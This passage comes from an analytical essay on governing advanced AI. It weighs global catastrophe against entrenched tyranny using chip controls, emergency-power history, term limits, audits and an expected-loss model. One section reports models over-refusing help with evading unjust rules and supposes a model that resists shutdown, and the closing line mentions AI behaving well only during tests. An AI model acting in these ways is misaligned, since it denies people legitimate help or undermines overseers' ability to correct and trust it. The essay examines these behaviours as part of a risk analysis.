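The division of control would have to include the chip factories. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that remote shut-off would concentrate control in a few chip-producing states, with the United States currently dominant. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) calls for several governments to authorise any shut-off. It cites a concern that even American allies might avoid chips that someone else could disable. If they did, efforts to prevent catastrophe would be weaker, because buyers who distrust chips with a remote shut-off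 have a reason to look for chips without one.

Aarne and Petrie describe a worse failure, in which one state secretly discovers how to free a large number of its chips from the common rules. The other members would want to change the rules quickly, but if every state had to sign the change, the cheater could veto it. The veto, which was meant to prevent domination, would then help the cheater dominate by leaving it as the only state not bound by the rules.

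### Expiry dates

An authority with an expiry date ends unless those who want it to continue act to extend it. Forethought's plan for an AGI project borrows this idea from Intelsat's renegotiation, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* recommends expiry dates for rules on chips.

Emergency powers are a useful test of safeguards against permanent rule, because governments receive them in a crisis and are supposed to give them up afterwards. About 90 percent of constitutions provide for emergencies, according to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*.

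In the United States, the National Emergencies Act of 1976 lets the president declare an emergency, which unlocks powers in 137 legal provisions, as Goitein (2025) explains in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*. A declaration lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Congress could originally end one by a simple majority, but the Supreme Court ruled such votes unconstitutional in 1983. Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, notes that Congress now needs two-thirds majorities to overcome a presidential veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end an emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall, but he vetoed the resolution and it failed.

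The United States now has 48 national emergencies in force, according to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*. The oldest began in November 1979, after Iranians took American embassy staff hostage. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, but every president since has renewed the emergency, according to Little (2025).

Most of these emergencies support economic sanctions, and they have not ended American democracy. Courts can also still set limits. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down global tariffs that Trump had imposed under emergency powers. But an expiry date does little to limit a power if the person who holds it can extend it alone.

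Hungary had a seemingly stricter rule, under which a state of danger has lasted only 30 days since November 2022 unless parliament authorises an extension, but the governing majority kept extending it by six months at a time. Earlier in 2022, the majority had amended the constitution to let the government declare a state of danger over a war in a neighbouring country, and the government declared one the same day. In 2020 a minister had promised that the special powers would end "sooner than in most European countries", according to Telex's *After six years special legal order ends in Hungary* (2026). The powers ended on 14 May 2026, after the government had lost an election. Daily News Hungary reports that parliament had by then converted emergency decrees into permanent law.

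Hungary is an extreme case, but a study of 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 found that they were 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency (Lührmann and Rooney 2020, *Autocratization by Decree*). Emergencies may not have caused all of the increase, since a government already in trouble has more reason to declare one.

Emergency powers can fail to give a leader control. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, he ordered soldiers to seize the parliament building. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* credits public protest, parliamentary staff and hesitation among the security forces with stopping him that night.

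### What happens when leaders reach their term limits

Term limits restrict how long one person can hold office. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* covers 234 presidents in 106 countries from 2000. About a third of those who reached the end of their terms tried to stay in office, and about two-thirds of these succeeded, so roughly 22 percent of presidents who reached the limit stayed past it.

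None of the presidents who tried to stay past their term limits simply ignored the constitution. Two-thirds of the attempts involved amending it. Other presidents adopted a new constitution and claimed that their earlier terms no longer counted, or asked friendly judges to reinterpret the limit. Courts helped in 30 percent of the successful cases, and only one court, in Colombia, stopped an attempt. Popular resistance caused most of the failures. In Burkina Faso, for example, protesters burned down the parliament.

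If each of an authority's leaders had an independent 22 percent chance of overstaying, there would be about a 92 percent chance that at least one of the first ten would overstay. One leader overstaying is not permanent rule, but an authority meant to last for centuries would have many leaders who could overstay.

The figure would be much lower if the authority resembled a well-established democracy. Ginsburg, Elkins and Melton (2011), in *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits*, found that leaders of such democracies obey term limits remarkably often. They think the clarity of the limits probably helps, since everyone can see when a term has ended. Dixon and Landau (2020), in *Constitutional End Games*, add that would-be authoritarians are more willing to leave if they can run again later. An AI authority could therefore set a fixed date for each director to leave and allow them to return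 after a gap.

These limits held partly because people could protest and soldiers could hesitate. They might not hold if an authority had automated enforcement.

Expiry can also weaken catastrophe control. If the ban on dangerous training lapsed with the authority, a state that wanted to build a forbidden system could prepare for that date, and members could demand favours in return for renewing the ban. Chips could instead be designed to block large training runs when their permission expired, so that ending the authority would not allow anyone to resume dangerous training. But this would also stop useful work, and governments might then renew a bad authority just to get their chips running again.

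### A right to leave

A member that can leave can escape bad rule without persuading or defeating the others. But a member can also leave to escape limits on dangerous technology, as North Korea did when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty before testing a nuclear bomb.

Chips with built-in rules would slow departures. A state could not rewrite the rules on its existing chips by itself, so it would have to make new chips without the controls, which would give other states time to react. Aarne and Petrie suggest that countries could even divide the chip supply chain so that no state or bloc could make chips independently. That would be excellent protection against a breakout, but it would leave a mistreated member with almost no way to become independent in AI.

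An agreement can sometimes be safer if states can leave it quickly. When an agreement relies on inspections, other states can abandon the limits as soon as they catch a cheater, so cheating gains little. But if the rules are built into everyone's chips, a state that has secretly learned to disable them may gain a longer lead while the others try to do the same. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an inspection agreement would probably be more stable, provided it dealt with the dangers that prompted it.

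Other governments might not know why a country was leaving the authority, because a country escaping oppression and one racing to build superintelligence might both expel inspectors and build chip factories. The authority could let countries leave its other institutions but keep them under the AI limits. This would protect their schools and courts from its control, but the countries would have little defence if the authority used AI against them.

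### Outside audit

Auditors can look for abuse by an authority as well as for cheating by its members. How much they catch depends on the kind of cheating. Aarne and Petrie suggest examining a random sample of finished chips, perhaps one in a thousand. If someone has tampered with *n* chips, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>:

| Tampered chips | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
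|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

The sample would be fairly good at exposing a secret training project that needed thousands of chips, but nearly useless against a thief who needed only one tampered chip to extract a powerful model. Other protections would have to prevent that kind of theft.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) is a useful starting point for designing the authority itself, although it is about a project run by the US government. It proposes a board of technical experts with legal power to block new training, a team that estimates risks separately from the people managing them, a confidential way for staff to dissent, and an emergency pause that technical staff could trigger. These measures could expose either a dangerous model or a director trying to gain personal control. An international authority would also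 need auditors whom its own leaders could not appoint or dismiss, but each outsider with access could also leak the model.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) argues that the checks on an authority run by superintelligent AI would all weaken together if nobody could understand the AI's decisions. Courts, legislatures and auditors can serve as separate checks today because people in each can understand what officials are doing. Using another AI to explain the decisions would help only if it were independent, and ten auditors who relied on the same faulty system could all miss the same abuse.

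### AI systems that refuse

Developers could also train AI systems to refuse orders that would help someone seize power, much as soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on crowds. Forethought's draft treaty calls for rules that prevent the project's AI from being loyal to any single country or person. The United States then couldn't order the AI to serve it alone, even with most of the votes.

The AI would first have to recognise a seizure of power. The presidents who evaded term limits used amendments, new constitutions and court rulings. A system trained to refuse only unlawful orders might have helped many of them.

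Current models may be too willing to defer to whoever makes the rules. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested seven model families with requests for help in evading rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate. The models declined to help in 75 percent of cases, even when they discussed what was wrong with the rule. The test used users' requests rather than orders to an army, so it provides little direct evidence about coups, but it suggests that models have trouble telling bad rules from good ones.

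Developers could train models to judge for themselves whether a government is legitimate, but a model that misjudged a legitimate government might refuse to help it stop a dangerous AI project. A model that also resisted being switched off would be worse, because the safeguard would have created a loss-of-control risk. A model that refuses to help but accepts shutdown is safer, though a ruler could replace it.

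One false argument might persuade every copy of a model, so an authority could use models from several developers, as long as no single official could retrain them all.

### When a safeguard protects the cheater

Vetoes show the conflict between the two risks most clearly. Suppose four governments share an authority, and a state outside the group starts a forbidden AI project. Each government has a 90 percent chance of agreeing to stop it, independently of the others. The table compares this with the earlier risk of autocratic aims:

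| Governments that must agree | Chance that enough agree to stop the project | Chance that enough have autocratic aims, if independent | The same, with a 5% chance of a shared shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99% | 59% | 52% |
| 2 | 99.6% | 18% | 16% |
| 3 | 95% | 2.7% | 6.3% |
| 4 | 66% | 0.16% | 5.1% |

Requiring the fourth government's consent cuts the risk of abuse from 2.7 to 0.16 percent if the leaders' aims are independent, but only from 6.3 to 5.1 percent if there is a shared shock. In both cases it also lowers the chance of stopping the project from 95 to 66 percent, or to zero if the cheater is itself a member with a veto.

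An authority could reduce the conflict by using different thresholds for different decisions. For example, any two of the four governments could halt a training run, while all four would have to agree before the authority gained new powers or used advanced AI itself. Two governments could still abuse this by halting their rivals' work and sparing their own, so a halt would have to apply to everyone's comparable projects. Kill switches on the authority's own AI are also useful because switching off a dangerous system can prevent both a catastrophe and a takeover.

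With rules like these, an authority could stop dangerous training and still be fairly easy to remove, as long as states obeyed its orders. If a state kept training in a guarded data centre, somebody would have to decide whether to attack it. Requiring all four governments to agree might give the state time to finish training. Letting one or two decide would give them command of a force that they might later use against the others.

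## Weighing the two risks against each other

Requiring more governments to agree before an authority can act makes the authority harder to abuse, but it can also give a cheating state time to finish a dangerous AI system. Whether the protection is worth the delay depends on how likely and how bad catastrophe and tyranny are. Nobody can measure these precisely, but a simple calculation shows which estimates matter most and how far they would have to change to reverse the conclusion.

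### A simple model

Expected loss = (1 − e<sup>−*cT*</sup>) + e<sup>−*cT*</sup> × *p* × *L*

The result is a share of what extinction would cost, so certain extinction is a loss of 100 percent. The formula has four inputs:

- *c* is the chance of an AI catastrophe in any one year.
- *T* is the length of the dangerous period in years. It might end when people learn to control advanced AI reliably or develop good defences against it.
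- *p* is the chance that humanity ends up under an entrenched global tyranny if it gets through the dangerous period.
- *L* is how bad such a tyranny would be compared with extinction. A value of 0.9 means nine-tenths as bad.

If the yearly hazard *c* is constant, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe for *T* years is e<sup>−*cT*</sup>, the same curve that Arbesman fitted to empires. The chance of a catastrophe in that time is 1 − e<sup>−*cT*</sup>. Tyranny adds to the loss only if humanity survives, so the formula multiplies *p* × *L* by the chance of survival.

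*Democratising Risk* urges scholars who estimate such risks to be open about their moral and empirical assumptions. Here *c*, *T* and *p* are empirical guesses. *L* is partly a moral judgement, so two people who agree on every fact could still choose different values for it.

### An illustrative example

The figures in this example are invented. The dangerous period lasts 50 years, and tyranny is 0.9 times as bad as extinction. Under weak governance, *c* is 0.5 percent a year and *p* is 10 percent. A world state cuts *c* to 0.05 percent a year but raises *p* to 25 percent.

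| | Weak governance | World state |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe within 50 years | 22% | 2% |
| Chance of surviving and then falling under tyranny | 8% | 24% |
| Expected loss | 29% | 24% |

The world state does better, but only slightly, because it mostly exchanges one disaster for another. The next table changes one figure at a time and leaves the rest alone:

| Figure | Value in the example | Weak governance is better if it is |
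|---|---|---|
| World state's *p* | 25% | above 30% |
| Weak governance's *p* | 10% | below 3% |
| World state's *c* | 0.05% | above 0.18% |
| Weak governance's *c* | 0.5% | below 0.37% |
| *T* | 50 years | below 36 years |
| *L* | 0.9 | above 1.18 |

Nobody knows enough to be sure that a world state's risk of tyranny is 25 percent rather than 30 percent, but that difference alone would reverse the ranking.

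The formula also exaggerates the harm of some catastrophes by counting each one as equal to extinction. A pandemic that killed a third of humanity, for example, would leave survivors who could rebuild. If the average catastrophe were half as bad as extinction, the expected loss would be 18 percent under weak governance and 23 percent under a world state.

### How long the tyranny would last

A high value for *L* makes sense for a tyranny that never ends. In *The Precipice*, Ord describes an unrecoverable dystopia as a world "with little or no value". But every tyranny so far either has ended or is too young to count as permanent.

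Suppose that humanity would otherwise have 10,000 good years ahead, that a year under tyranny is worth a tenth of a good year, and that a tyranny has the same chance of ending every year. *L* is then 0.9 times the average share of those 10,000 years that people spend under tyranny. In this version, *p* is the chance that a global tyranny begins, whether or not it lasts.

| Average length of the tyranny | *L* | Loss under weak governance | Loss under a world state |
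|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years, as for modern monarchies | 0.005 | 22% | 3% |
| 220 years, as for Arbesman's empires | 0.02 | 22% | 3% |
| 2,000 years | 0.18 | 24% | 7% |
| 10,000 years | 0.57 | 27% | 16% |
| It never ends | 0.9 | 29% | 24% |

If global tyrannies ended as quickly as past regimes did, the world state would be far better, because people can recover from 220 years of oppression but not from extinction. But those regimes had neighbours and relied on human soldiers. A global regime with an automated army would have neither weakness, so the bottom rows of the table may describe it better.

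The values in the table also depend on the good years resuming as soon as the tyranny falls. Ord does not take that for granted. In a passage quoted in an older version of 80,000 Hours' page on totalitarianism, he counts a dystopia as an existential catastrophe even if it ends, provided that it leaves humanity more likely to go extinct or collapse than to recover. If it leaves all of humanity's chances open, he calls it "a dark age". If a tyranny lasted 220 years on average but had an even chance of ending in a collapse from which nobody recovered, *L* would be about 0.51 instead of 0.02. Kemp warns that a modern collapse would probably be irreversible, so this possibility matters in practice.

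Some people think a permanent tyranny could be worse than extinction because it might fill the future with suffering. If it were twice as bad, *L* would be 2, and the loss would be 38 percent under weak governance and 51 percent under a world state. The world state would then have to keep its risk of tyranny below 18 percent to be the better choice.

### Published estimates

Caplan based his estimate of a 5 percent chance of a thousand-year totalitarian world government on the history of totalitarian regimes and on what might have prolonged them. Besides his estimates for different numbers of countries, he gave two for a future in which genetic screening for personality is cheap and accurate. These are 3 percent if people keep their reproductive freedom and 10 percent if governments regulate the technology extensively.

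80,000 Hours puts the risk at about 0.3 percent over roughly the next century by multiplying three guesses: a 25 percent chance that technology makes permanent rule possible, a 25 percent chance that somebody tries it, and a 5 percent chance that the attempt succeeds. Caplan's estimate is 5 percent over a thousand years. If the risk is the same in every century, that comes to about 0.5 percent per century, which is close to the 80,000 Hours estimate.

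Ord estimated in 2020 that unaligned AI has a 10 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century. According to Aird's (2020) database of such estimates, he combined a 50 percent chance that AI surpasses human intelligence this century with a 20 percent chance that humanity then loses control of its future. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance of* (2020) reports that his estimate of one in six for total existential risk already includes unrecoverable dystopia. Adding a separate risk of tyranny to that estimate would therefore count some tyrannies twice.

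Ord's figure for AI risk, 10 percent per century, is about 0.1 percent a year, which is below both the 0.5 percent in the example and the 0.37 percent at which the ranking flips. At that rate, weak governance would do better than the world state. But his figure leaves out AI-assisted terrorism and war, and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that his numbers are meant "to show the right order of magnitude".

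Estimates of the existential risk from AI differ by orders of magnitude. Aird's database includes figures as low as 0.05 percent, from James Fodor, and as high as 50 percent, from Buck Shlegeris. Fodor considered only one way AI might cause a catastrophe, which explains part of the thousandfold gap. The AI researcher Paul Christiano said of his own numbers, "If you asked me a second time you'll get all different numbers." Aird also warns that many estimators had seen one another's figures, so agreement among them is weak evidence.

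Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts about power centralisation alongside other risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. In late 2025, 272 experts took part in three rounds covering 24 risks from AI. They estimated the chance that each risk would cause catastrophic harm by late 2030, first if governments and companies carried on as before and then if they took practical, cost-effective precautions:

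| Risk | If nothing changes | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics, meaning a race that leads to unsafe AI | 17% | 7% |

The 18 percent estimate for power centralisation is 60 times the 80,000 Hours figure for permanent rule, even though it covers only five years, mainly because it includes much milder outcomes. Power centralisation here means that AI concentrates power and resources in a few hands, which need not involve tyranny. Harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. $100 billion is less than a tenth of one percent of annual world output. Saeri and colleagues admit that the levels may not match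 across types of harm, since authoritarian lock-in might belong with 100 million deaths instead of one million.

The estimates for the 24 risks also can't be added up into an overall chance of catastrophe. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if nothing changed. If those 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent or more. But one disaster could easily fall under several headings, and the experts were not asked for a combined figure.

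The main estimates therefore answer different questions:

| Who made it | What has to happen | Period | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan | A totalitarian world government forms and lasts 1,000 years | The next 1,000 years | 5% |
| 80,000 Hours | Somebody uses new technology to entrench their rule | About a century | 0.3% |
| Ord | Unaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe | A century | 10% |
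| Saeri and colleagues | Power centralisation causes at least $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | 5 years | 18% |

The model requires estimates of the risks of both catastrophe and tyranny under each of two designs, and nobody has published these. Caplan's conditional figures come closest, but they cover only tyranny. He also thought catastrophe much less likely than Ord did. In a 2008 post on Econlib, he wrote that of the threats covered in a book on global catastrophic risks, which included AI, only nuclear war gave him pause. His warning that "unification itself is the greater threat" therefore depends on a low estimate of the risk of catastrophe as well as a high estimate of the risk of tyranny.

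How long an authority lasts can matter more than how powerful it is. Caplan puts the risk of totalitarianism at 0.1 percent for a world that keeps all its countries and 25 percent for a single world government. If these figures replace the risks of tyranny in the example, the expected loss is 22 percent under weak governance and 24 percent under the world state. But the 25 percent is the chance that a world government becomes totalitarian within a thousand years. If it ran the same risk every year and dissolved after 50 years, its *p* would be about 1.4 percent and its expected loss below 4 percent.

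### The three designs compared

| | Confederal design | Hegemonic design | World state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe control | Can expose violations but may fail to stop a powerful state | Strong against weaker states, but nobody polices the leader's own AI | Potentially the strongest, though it could be careless with its own AI |
| Ease of capture | Hard, because a tyrant would need to control many governments | Easy, because control of one government may be enough | Depends on how well the constitution divides power |
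| Ease of removal | Members can leave or withhold money and troops | Others can resist until the leader gains a decisive advantage | Nobody outside can help, so removal depends on voters, officials and soldiers |
| Feasibility | Weak versions already exist, but strict inspection would be hard to agree on | One state could try it alone, at the risk of war | Very unlikely within the next few decades |

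The hegemonic design leaves the most advanced AI project unsupervised and is the easiest to capture. Its main advantage is that it needs nobody's consent, so it could come about even if nobody had judged it the best choice.

A confederation can be the better choice even if it has less control over AI than a world state would. Suppose it raised the risk of tyranny only from 10 to 12 percent. In the example, it would then do as well as the world state if it cut the yearly risk of catastrophe by a third, from 0.5 to 0.33 percent, even though the world state would cut it by nine-tenths.

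The Delphi study gives some reason to think that modest measures could achieve a reduction of that size. Its experts expected practical precautions to cut the risk from competitive dynamics by more than half. However, Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the precautions vague, so each expert may have imagined different ones.

A world state's advantage in controlling catastrophe may also be smaller than the example assumes. According to Aird's database, Ord guessed that if the great powers were certain not to fight one another in the next century, existential risk would fall by only about a tenth. For a world state to cut the risk by nine-tenths, the rest of the reduction would have to come from policing dangerous technology and ending races to build it. Jebari and Adler expect such gains but say their size is difficult to predict.

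The confederation's advantage in ease of removal goes beyond the right to leave. The Cato Institute essay against world government suggests that the democratisation of Spain and Portugal probably helped inspire the spread of democracy in Latin America. Members of a confederation could still inspire one another in this way, but a tyrannical world state could prevent any part of its territory from becoming such an example.

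### What the model hides

Catastrophe and tyranny can each lead to the other, though the formula treats them as separate risks. Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that totalitarian rule creates some of the people who would destroy civilisation if they could. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites an alien invasion after Red Guards beat her father to death. A novel cannot show how common such people are, but if the effect is real, an oppressive authority would give more people a motive for the attacks it was created to prevent.

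Fear of catastrophe can also lead people to accept tyranny, as Thiel warned. Preventing AI accidents would then protect freedom as well as lives, so a measure that lowered *c* could lower *p* too.

Weak governance has its own risk of tyranny, because the winner of an ungoverned AI race might come to rule everyone. In the example, this risk is 10 percent. If it were below 3 percent, weak governance would be the better choice, so the case for a world state depends largely on how likely the race is to end in tyranny. Tabarrok goes further than most critics and concludes that empowering a global government would probably increase existential risk overall. In this model, that conclusion holds only if a global government would add more risk of tyranny than it removed, and if that net increase would be larger than any reduction in the risk of catastrophe.

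The formula also assumes that the world state exists from the first day. In the example, its advantage would disappear if creating it took about 14 years or more and the old risk of catastrophe continued during that time. Wendt guessed that a world state would take 100 or 200 years to form. Trying to speed this up by force could be even worse, because a 6 percent chance of starting a catastrophic war would cancel the whole advantage.

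### The value of reversible choices

What people learn about AI in the coming years could change which design is best. One important unknown is whether advanced AI will reliably obey the people who control it. If it does, loss of control is unlikely, but a tyrant could trust an automated army. If AI is hard to control, catastrophe is more likely and automated tyranny is less likely.

Suppose the two cases are equally likely, again with invented figures:

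| | AI is obedient | AI is hard to control |
|---|---|---|
| Weak governance: *c* | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Weak governance: *p* | 15% | 5% |
| World state: *c* | 0.01% | 0.09% |
| World state: *p* | 45% | 5% |

The averages are the same as in the original example, but now the best design depends on which case is true. If people could find out after ten years, they could also change course. These are the expected losses over the same 50 years:

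| Choice | AI is obedient | AI is hard to control | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak governance throughout | 18% | 39% | 28% |
| World state throughout | 41% | 9% | 25% |
| Weak governance for ten years, then a world state if AI is hard to control | 18% | 16% | 17% |
| World state for ten years, then weak governance if AI is obedient | 17% | 9% | 13% |

Both flexible choices are much better than either permanent one. Starting with a world state is best, because it protects people from catastrophe while they learn, but only if the world state agrees to dissolve. If AI turned out to be obedient, the rulers would have the means to stay in power just when they were supposed to give it up. If the chance that they would refuse were more than about one in three, starting with weak governance would be better.

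Most real choices are less extreme than creating or dissolving a world state. Governments could build the off switch that Barnett recommends, with registered chips and monitoring equipment, and use it only if AI proved hard to control. The equipment could help a future tyrant, but far less than an army would.

Waiting is not fully reversible either, because nobody can recall a published algorithm or a dangerous model that has spread. Governments might also learn less than they hoped from ten years of waiting, particularly if AI systems behaved well only during tests.
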